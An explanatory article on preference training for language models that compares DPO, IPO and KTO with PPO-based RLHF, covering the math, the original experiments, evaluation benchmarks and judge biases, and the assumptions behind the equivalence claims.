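# Whether DPO, IPO and KTO match PPO-based RLHF at lower complexity

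## Training on preferences with a reward model and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, and it became a standard last step in building chat assistants. In 2023 and early 2024, researchers proposed three simpler methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They train the language model directly on the judgements, much as one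 would train a classifier. Researchers have argued since 2024 over whether these methods perform as well as PPO-based RLHF.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

A pre-trained language model has learned to continue text, not to answer requests, so developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss is −log π(y | x), averaged over the prompt-response pairs, where x is the prompt, y is the response, and π is the policy, meaning the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.

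Demonstrations show what a good response looks like but not which of two plausible responses is worse, and they cost more to collect than comparisons. A preference pair records this comparison by marking one of two responses to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response apologises, explains and offers a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to plead busyness and let the professor deal with it. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their labels are noisy, as two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

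The Bradley–Terry model turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

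The assumption that each response has a single score rules out circular preferences, but the pooled preferences of several people can be circular. Zeng and colleagues construct an example that no assignment of rewards can reproduce, in which three people each have consistent preferences, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimises

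−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the preference pairs, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. When the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; when it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs in the wrong order do most of the teaching. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their policy of 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. In a test of how far such models generalise, they predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which people agree with one another. It also means that the score which drives the whole second stage disagrees with a given person on more than a quarter of comparisons.

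### The objective

In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts and responses sampled from the policy. π_ref is the reference model, usually the frozen SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

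Without the reward term, the best policy would be the reference model itself. The KL term discourages the policy from moving too far from that model. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike them. A policy that maximises the score without restraint will eventually produce such text, and the score will keep rising after true quality has begun to fall. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit this over-optimisation. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give a related reason, that the penalty stops the policy from degenerating, and they found that the choice of β affected their results.

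The best policy under this objective is π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β makes this policy favor high-reward responses more strongly. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy produces the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible to compute, so developers approach the best policy step by step with an algorithm such as PPO.

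### One step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents PPO as a general reinforcement learning method and tests it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, each token is an action.

At the start of each step, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts and the policy writes a response to each. These prompts need no human labels; InstructGPT had a pool of 31,000. The reward model then gives each finished response a score. At every token, the algorithm also subtracts a KL penalty equal to β times the log-ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

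The algorithm then estimates how much each token contributed to the reward. It uses a value network, which predicts at each point in the response how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than predicted. Suppose the value network predicts a final score of 1.2 halfway through a response, and the response ends up scoring 2.0. The tokens written after that point share credit for the extra 0.8. The usual estimator takes the change in prediction from before to after each token and adds the changes at later tokens, with decaying weights.

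Last comes the update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and let A be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For a token with probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat from there on. For a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.08. If an earlier update has moved the token the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the training signal that pulls it back survives. Clipping is what allows PPO to make several updates on one batch before it throws the batch away. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the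 algorithm averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty at all, a figure that owes much to a collapse on one of the seven.

So PPO uses four networks. The policy and the value network learn during the run, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. The value network is the most troublesome. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make accurate predictions at every token even though the reward model usually scores only the last one.

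REINFORCE-style methods do without PPO's value model by weighting each whole response by its reward, in some variants after subtracting the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps PPO's clipped update but samples a group of responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. These methods still need a reward model unless a program can check the answers instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists the group's size and the diversity of its rewards among the factors that affect the quality of GRPO's advantage estimate. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, all their advantages are zero.

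### Offline, semi-online and online training

PPO trains the policy on responses it has just generated, while DPO in its original form uses responses collected beforehand. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places both on one scale by the number of updates, s, between syncs of the latest weights to the copy of the model that generates responses.

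The number of updates between rounds of new responses, s, determines how old the training data can get. In a run of 1,000 updates, offline training uses responses that were all generated before the first update, so s is infinite. Semi-online training with s = 100 generates new responses ten times, so the policy trains on responses at most 99 updates old. Online training, with s = 1, generates new responses before every update. The choice hardly matters at the start, because the policy still resembles the model that generated the offline responses. By update 900, the policy has changed, but offline training is still correcting the earlier model's responses and has no examples of any faults the policy has developed since.

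Online training does not require new human judgements. In PPO, the preference pairs used to train the reward model can stay fixed while the model scores new responses. DPO can use a reward model in the same way. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several responses to each instruction, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. DPO can therefore run anywhere on the scale from offline to online, but this kind of online DPO needs a reward model again and so loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

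### How researchers measure the results

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so most comparisons report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed baseline model's. The judge is usually a stronger language model, because human raters are slow and expensive. The main support for this practice comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

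AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark that appears most often in this dispute, has 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Its win rates depend heavily on response length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) reports that one model's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be as detailed as possible. The paper corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model that wrote the response, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then computing the win rate with the length term set to zero. After the correction, the same change in prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The models that fell furthest on the corrected leaderboard were open models trained with RLHF, so an uncorrected win rate is a poor guide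 to what preference training has achieved.

Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, down to 500 demanding ones. The judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into scores. In their test, the benchmark separated 87% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 23% for the older MT-Bench. This is useful for comparing two models that differ only in their training loss.

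Scores from different judges are not comparable. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, one trained model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 83.1% with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 60.1% with another. The ranking of methods changed less between judges than the scores did.

The known biases of model judges have changed over time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. They also padded answers with a reworded copy of their own list, which fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. They saw signs that some judges favour their own output, but had too little data to be sure. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) repeated such tests on five models from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no preference for the first position. However, the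 two responses in its position test were identical, and even the 2023 judges called identical answers a tie, so the result is weaker than it looks. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds that judges handling both images and text are sensitive to order, more sensitive to length, and inclined to favour their own responses.

Judges' preference for formatting now looks like a bigger problem than their preference for length. On pairs with the same content, four of Soumik's five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the version with headings and bullet points. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on a small sample. The preference for length varied from 0.44 for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Length control does not correct for formatting, so a training method that produces more bullet points can gain a few points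 of win rate from that alone.

Tests with checkable answers can be scored without a judge. Ivison and colleagues, for example, included grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and two sets of programming tasks among their eleven benchmarks. But scores on such tests can be noisy. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 50 solutions to every problem, and their standard errors were still 4.3 to 7.0 points on the competition set AMC23, compared with about half a point on a test set of 1,980 problems. Tests with checkable answers also cover only part of what preference training is meant to improve.

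### The three answers in dispute

One view is that the direct methods are enough. DPO pursues the same objective as PPO-based RLHF with a single supervised loss on preference pairs, and even Ivison and colleagues, whose results favour PPO, say DPO takes less computation, time and engineering effort.

Properly tuned PPO may outperform DPO. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models with each method on the same five datasets. The PPO models scored higher for every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points across the benchmarks.

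The remaining answer is that fresh samples matter, whatever the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online and semi-online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and that all three clearly beat offline DPO. On this view, a comparison like the one from 2024, which set an online method against an offline one, credits the algorithm with an advantage that may be due to the data.

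## DPO and the case that one supervised loss is enough

The formula that gives the best policy for a reward can be inverted to express the reward in terms of the policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy. The language model can then be trained directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. They claimed that DPO optimizes the same objective as PPO-based RLHF and, with almost no tuning, performs at least as well.

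### From the best policy to the loss

For a single prompt x, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling term, the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

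Putting this expression back into the objective shows why π* is the best policy. The objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but they could not compute Z(x), which has about 10^235 terms even for responses of just 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by using the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

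r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

The sigmoid of the right-hand side is the chance that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻, now written without any reward. The best policy π* is still unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the π that makes the recorded choices most likely. For each preference pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

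This is the reward model's loss with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the policy's implicit reward for a response. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, such as the ones InstructGPT's labelers produced.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards in this form does not limit which preferences or best policies they can represent. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Each family of such rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability.

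The loss takes fewer than a dozen lines of code. It needs the log-probabilities of two existing responses under the policy and the reference model. Training requires no text generation or value network. The simplest recipe is to sample pairs from the SFT model, have people label them, and use that model as the reference. Public preference datasets often come from a model that others cannot access. For those datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, so that it would assign reasonable probability to the responses in the data.

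### What an update does to a pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

with r̂ for the implicit reward. Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. If the rejected response leads by 2, the weight is 0.88. If the chosen one leads by 2, it is 0.12.

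Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −44. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. After some training with β = 0.1, the policy gives the chosen response −40 and the rejected one −45. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The loss has fallen to −log σ(0.3), about 0.554, and the weight to 0.43.

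The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely, so the odds between them have shifted by a factor of 20. Yet the model predicts only a 57% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response. To predict 73%, the odds would have to shift by a factor of 22,000, which the RLHF objective also requires at this β.

The loss depends only on the margin. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −44 and −49, the margin would again be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, even though the chosen response would have become less likely. This allows likelihood displacement, one of DPO's known training failures.

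The reference model is frozen, so it appears in the gradient only through the weight. Without the weight, nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tested an unweighted baseline, unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. On summarisation it produced long strings of the word "when". The weight in DPO thus serves the purpose of the KL penalty that PPO calculates on every sampled response, but it works by limiting the update on each pair and applies only to responses in the dataset.

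### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, a controlled experiment, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure what the methods were supposed to maximise. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs in each set of four.

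A method can always gain more reward by drifting further from the reference model, so the DPO paper plots reward against KL divergence. The sweep of 22 runs included four KL targets for PPO and four values of β for DPO, with each policy measured every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL. It also beat two versions of PPO that trained on the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward, one of them with extra tuning.

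That last comparison is the most telling in the paper. PPO had the right reward, so errors in a reward model can't explain why it earned less reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO's updates were too noisy. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but PPO estimates its updates from samples, and uncentred rewards make those estimates noisy. PPO uses a value network to centre the rewards, and that network can be hard to train. In DPO, the constant cancels out of the loss. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other ways a PPO run can go wrong.

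The advantage may not carry over to messier tasks. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compared DPO, PPO and its own method, P3O, on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO got the highest average reward but also drifted furthest from the reference model, while PPO got the lowest reward and drifted least. When GPT-4 judged the responses, DPO won only 45.4% of comparisons with P3O. P3O's developers had an interest in that result, but it suggests that DPO's reward gains on real dialogue came with an increase in KL divergence that didn't appear in the sentiment task.

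The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO both started from the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and used human preferences collected by OpenAI. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate fell to about that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the SFT model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

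Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, in a sample of 272. GPT-4's preference depended on the wording of its instructions. When asked which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's only 47% of the time; when asked to consider conciseness as well, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording for their main results because it tracked the human raters more closely. That is a sensible choice, but the change in wording moved DPO's win rate by seven points, and 54% is only four points above an even split.

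They also tested both summarisers on news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. PPO had also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use, and this extra data might be expected to help it generalise.

For the third task, single-turn dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to the baseline, the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, which has to generate 128 responses for each query. But the dialogue experiment contains no working PPO model. The researchers tried a public one and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they treated best-of-128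 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

### How strong the PPO baseline was

The claim that DPO matches PPO on real human preferences therefore rests mostly on the summarisation task, where PPO's 57% looks low. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already trained summarisers with PPO on the same task. Their labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, about the size of GPT-J, this rose to around 65% after a correction for length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt that work with open models and got nearly 80% for their best 6.9-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

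These win rates come from different judges, so they can't be used to measure how much better PPO could have done in 2023. GPT-4, instructed to reward conciseness, may have judged PPO's summaries more harshly than OpenAI's labelers did. Still, both results suggest that PPO could have done better, as does *Back to Basics* (2024). It trained models on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogue data with RLOO, a REINFORCE-style method that is simpler than PPO, and RLOO's win rates were 10.3 to 32.1 points above PPO's. An ordinary PPO run can therefore fall well short of what reinforcement learning can achieve on these datasets. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues found that more carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in all their experiments.

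A defender of DPO can reply that if PPO needs expert tuning to outperform DPO, the untuned comparison is the relevant one for most people. Huang and colleagues needed more than 20 implementation details to reproduce the OpenAI results, and two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models still over-optimised so badly that they produced summaries without spaces between the words. The reward rose in both runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues barely adjusted β for DPO. Their results support the claim that DPO performs well with little tuning, but they are weak evidence about the best that either method can do.

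The models were also small, with at most 6 billion parameters, while the largest InstructGPT policy of the year before had 175 billion. The tasks required little text; for example, the reference summaries in OpenAI's version of TL;DR are at most 48 tokens long. Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. They also left open whether DPO has its own form of over-optimisation, after seeing its win rate on dialogue dip slightly late in training.

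### What the proof of equivalence assumes

The algebra promises more than the experiments tested, and it holds under these conditions:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward. DPO builds the model into its loss, just as a reward model does.
2. The preference pairs cover the responses that the policy might give, and there are enough of them to pin down the differences in reward.
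3. The policy class, meaning the set of policies the network can represent, contains the best policy π*.

They require the reference model to give every response nonzero probability and training to find the minimum of the loss.

The first condition fails in the sentiment experiment. The classifier always marked the more positive continuation as chosen, however small the difference, whereas under Bradley–Terry a small difference in reward should produce a nearly even split. DPO still did well there, so it can work even when the condition doesn't hold.

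An example from Xu and colleagues illustrates the second. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain a single pair, in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses. A policy that gives the first response 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% minimises the loss, though nobody has judged the third response. In their example the reference model never produces the third response, so PPO's KL penalty rules out this policy. The example lies outside what Rafailov and colleagues proved, because their proof assumes the reference model gives every response some probability. But real reference models give most responses a probability very close to zero, and the loss on the pair doesn't constrain those responses either.

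The third condition is easy to miss because neural networks don't appear in the derivation. The derivation finds the best policy among all possible probability distributions, but the loss trains a network that can represent only some of them. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes the original setting as tabular, meaning that every combination of prompt and response has its own adjustable number. It argues that this assumption often fails in practice, particularly when the reward model is much smaller than the policy.

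DPO and RLHF can agree without all of these conditions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two return the same policy from the same data if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the optimum lies within the policy class, and both optimisations are exact. The theorem assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even if coverage is poor or the choices do not follow Bradley–Terry. Good coverage and Bradley–Terry choices are needed to conclude that the shared policy is the best one for the people who gave the labels. Without them, RLHF can go wrong along with DPO.

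Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the reference model must not rank chosen responses too far below rejected ones. They acknowledge that when it does, the best policy under the RLHF objective also favours the rejected response. Their condition therefore seems to concern whether the methods' shared target is good more than whether they share it.

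No real training run achieves exact optimisation, and some evidence suggests that the shortfall matters. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same TL;DR pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The DPO policies' implicit rewards predicted human choices in the validation set less accurately than the explicit reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. Huang and colleagues suspect that the form of the reward is part of the reason. A reward model can change its score a great deal by adjusting its final layer, while a DPO policy has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to change its implicit reward by the same amount.

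## IPO and KTO, and whether the choice of loss matters

DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it requires paired responses. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption so that one-sided comparisons can't override the penalty for leaving the reference model. KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. IPO and KTO each beat DPO in the papers that introduced them, but IPO's tests involved no language model and KTO's involved little tuning.

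### Why one-sided comparisons override β

Let h be the shift in a pair's log-odds since the start of training:

h = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)) − log(π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh). If every label favours the same response, this loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as h grows, and in the limit the policy never produces the rejected response. β only changes how quickly the loss falls as h grows. For the loss to reach 0.05, h must be about 3 when β is 1 and about 30 when β is 0.1, but in both cases a larger h would lower the loss further.

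Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a response that wins 100% of the time must have an infinitely higher reward than the alternative, which outweighs any KL penalty. Nearly unanimous preferences cause a milder form of the problem, because a response that wins with probability q has a reward log(q / (1 − q)) higher than the alternative. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to that gap, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though the second change affects fewer than one judgment in a hundred.

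People rarely agree completely, but a small dataset can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three labelers will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

PPO-based RLHF fits its reward model under the same assumption, so in theory it has the same weakness. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem in practice because its reward model is regularised. This keeps the scores finite, and a policy trained on finite scores stays closer to the reference model. If they are right, DPO loses a safeguard by removing the reward model. They didn't test this, and they note that stopping DPO early gives some of the same protection.

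### IPO's fixed target

IPO replaces the reward in the policy's objective with the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one drawn from μ, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. It then subtracts τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ) / τ) after rescaling, where p(y ≻ μ) is how often y beats a response from μ. Comparing two responses removes the rescaling term, as it does in DPO, and leaves

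h = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)) / τ

If developers knew the win rates, they could train the policy to match the right-hand side by least squares. A preference dataset holds only individual verdicts, but Azar and colleagues proved that these are enough. As long as both responses come independently from μ, the difference in win rates can give way to a 1 when y won and a 0 when it lost, and the expected loss changes only by a constant. Each pair then counts twice. With the chosen response first, it contributes (h − 1/τ)². With the order reversed, it contributes h². The average of the two is

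½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant, so IPO minimises (h − 1/(2τ))². The policy has a target margin of 1/(2τ) for every pair.

With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so training raises the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one until they have grown by a factor of e⁵, about 148. In the earlier DPO example, where the odds shifted by a factor of 20, h is 3 and the IPO loss is 4. If h were 7, the IPO loss would also be 4 and the next update would reduce h, whereas DPO's loss would be lower at 7 than at 5.

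IPO also responds differently from DPO when labelers disagree. Suppose labelers split 80–20 on a pair, and nothing else in the data affects it. With τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest at h = 3, which multiplies the odds by 20. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest at h = 13.9, which multiplies them by about a million. β and τ are on different scales, and a larger β would lower DPO's figure. But if the split were 100–0, no finite h would minimize the DPO loss, whatever the value of β.

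*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair the wrong way round, because IPO's fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. This happens when the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ). For example, if the rejected response starts out 400 times as likely as the chosen one and τ is 0.1, a perfect fit leaves it 2.7 times as likely.

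The target also applies only to the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio of their probabilities near the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep each probability near its reference value. Both can fall together, so IPO doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. IPO also still needs good coverage. Azar and colleagues show that, like DPO, it can leave the probability of a response outside the dataset unconstrained. Their analysis concerns a fixed dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studies preference training on fresh samples, with IPO as one of its starting points.

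### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible responses. In the simplest one, the first of two responses always wins and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. DPO's best policy produces the first response 100% of the time for any regularization strength τ (usually written β in DPO). IPO's best policy produces it 99.3% of the time when τ = 0.1, 62% when τ = 1 and 51% when τ = 10.

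They then trained policies with three adjustable numbers, one per response, for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The first dataset had three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. DPO ended up always choosing A at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ rose. They also report that DPO drives a response with no recorded wins to zero probability. The dataset printed for that run never includes that response, so neither loss could have changed its number. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the result hard to check.

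The last problem had four responses and some circular preferences. D beat each of the others 75% of the time, while A beat B 99% of the time but lost to C 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose D and DPO chose A. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to A's lopsided record against B. That explanation is doubtful, because when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, which also puts D first. DPO's choice may instead have come from how they sampled the pairs or ran the optimisation.

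The runs confirm that DPO's penalty has no effect when DPO trains to convergence on one-sided data. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in language models, which are usually trained for only one or two passes over tens of thousands of comparisons. Azar and colleagues left testing this on language models to later work.

### KTO's single responses

DPO and IPO can't use a user's "thumbs down" on one response unless someone also judges a second response to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that labels on single responses are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than preference pairs, and they designed a loss that needs only these labels.

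KTO is based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people value gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. They are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula raises the size of the gain or loss to a power (median 0.88) and multiplies losses by a further factor (median 2.25).

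KTO treats a response's log-ratio, r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), as the outcome. It replaces the power with a sigmoid, because the power made training numerically unstable. The value of a response is

λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is marked good

λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is marked bad

where z₀ is the reference point and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") responses. The loss is the weight minus the value, averaged over the data. Take β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights at 1. A good response with r = 12 has a value of σ(1), or 0.73, and a loss of 0.27. A bad response with the same r has a value of 0.27 and a loss of 0.73.

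In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, but computing it properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This estimate is biased but takes little compute, and KTO does not backpropagate through it.

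The reference point z₀ keeps the policy from increasing the value of good responses by raising r equally for every response. Suppose the policy has become more inclined to write in the style of the dataset, so that r is about 5 for every response in the batch, even when the response is paired with the wrong prompt. Then z₀ is also about 5, and a good response with r = 5 has a value of 0.5, the same as before training. To increase that value, the policy has to raise r for good responses by more than it raises r for unrelated text.

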